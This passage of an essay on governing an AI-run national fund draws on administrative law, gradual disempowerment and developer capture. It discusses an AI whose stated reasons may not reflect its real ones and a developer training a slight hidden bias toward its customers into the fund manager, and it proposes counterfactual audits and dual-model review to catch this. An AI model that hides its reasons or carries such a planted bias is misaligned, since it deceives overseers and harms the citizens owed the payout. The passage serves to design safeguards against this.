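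### What administrative law can offer

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes the American legal rules for controlling government agencies that may drift from their purpose and that know more than the politicians who created them and the judges who review them. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but several of these rules would suit an AI-managed fund.

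| Rule for American agencies | A version for an AI-run fund |
|---|---|
| Congress must give an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency | The mandate states an aim and limits that a court could apply |
| Congress must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance | The AI can't close a whole industry unless the law plainly allows it |
| The agency must give its true reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards | The fund records the reasons before it acts |
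| The agency must hear from the people its rules affect, and consider what they say | The fund publishes plans for large closures and answers objections |

Judges can apply most of these rules without knowing whether a decision was right. They ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its reasons, much as the New Zealand court did with the Guardians' vague policies. Public comments can also supply facts that the agency lacked. For example, a town's residents may know that the factory the AI plans to close is the only one that can repair the local hospital's equipment.

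In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that give them power. A fund law should likewise give a court, not the AI, the final say on what the mandate means. Ministers shouldn't have the final say either. In Malaysia, the federal government could decide what the national interest was, and therefore how far its own power reached.

An AI's true reasons can be harder to establish than a human official's. Officials sometimes leave emails and drafts that show what they were thinking, whereas an AI's stated reasons may have played no part in its choice. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's inner workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more about an AI's motives than anyone can learn about an official's. For now, auditors can rerun the decision with one fact changed. If the AI says it is closing a factory because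 demand has fallen, a copy given figures showing steady demand should keep the factory open.

### A state that doesn't need its taxpayers

Courts and legislatures can only restrain a fund while the government has reasons to obey them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their citizens partly because they needed their taxes and labor, so a government that treated its citizens badly became poorer and weaker. If machines do most of the work, governments lose this reason to look after people, even without a coup or a rebellious AI.

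An economy-wide fund would worsen the problem because it would concentrate the country's income. A government that controlled the fund could pay its police and officials without collecting taxes. Saudi Arabia is a partial comparison. Feldstein and Vittori quote the analyst Stephan Roll, who writes that the crown prince can use the sovereign fund's resources to "purchase the loyalty of politically important factions". But Norway remains a democracy even though a quarter of its budget comes from its fund. It was already a democracy when it found oil, however, and it still relies on taxes for the rest of its budget.

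Insulation and override powers would both have to work without the pressure that workers and taxpayers now exert. A strike over an unfair decision achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' labor. The law could preserve some of that pressure by giving every adult an equal claim to the payout, barring governments from withholding it from their opponents, and letting citizens enforce the claim in court. Citizens' votes would still count, but only if whoever controlled the fund accepted the election result.

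### Capture through the developer

Insulation and override powers do little to stop the company that built the AI, or the engineers who train it, from controlling the fund. Jho Low held no position at 1MDB, the Malaysian state fund, yet its managers did what he asked. A developer could likewise direct a fund through its AI without holding office there, and without having to convince staff that it spoke for someone powerful.

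Returns would be nearly useless for detecting a small bias in an AI fund manager. Suppose a developer trains the manager of a $1 trillion fund to favour the developer's customers slightly, which costs the fund 0.02 percentage points a year, or $200 million. If luck typically moves the yearly return by one percentage point, the loss would take about 10,000 years to stand out clearly. A minister with full power to override the manager would have no reason to use it, because nothing would seem wrong.

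Tests that swap company names could reveal a simple bias, but they might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a vote on a merger that a particular customer wants. The fund could have models from two unrelated developers judge each large purchase and shareholder vote, and have people decide when the models disagree. A company trying to buy a vote would then have to corrupt both developers, or corrupt one and hope that the people reviewing the disagreement sided with that developer's model. The fund's engineers can also alter a model's training, so they need similar checks, and no single person should be able to change the model that is running.

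An economy-wide fund would probably own much of the company that built its AI manager, so the AI would vote on who runs the company that trains it. Someone other than the AI or its developer should cast those votes and decide when to renew the developer's contract.

A politician could also get around the fund's protections through the developer. In Korea, the pressure passed from the president to a ministry and then to the fund's investment chief. With an AI manager, it might pass from a minister to a developer that depends on government contracts, and reach the fund as a routine software update. The register of contacts with officials would therefore have to cover the developer's staff as well as the fund's.
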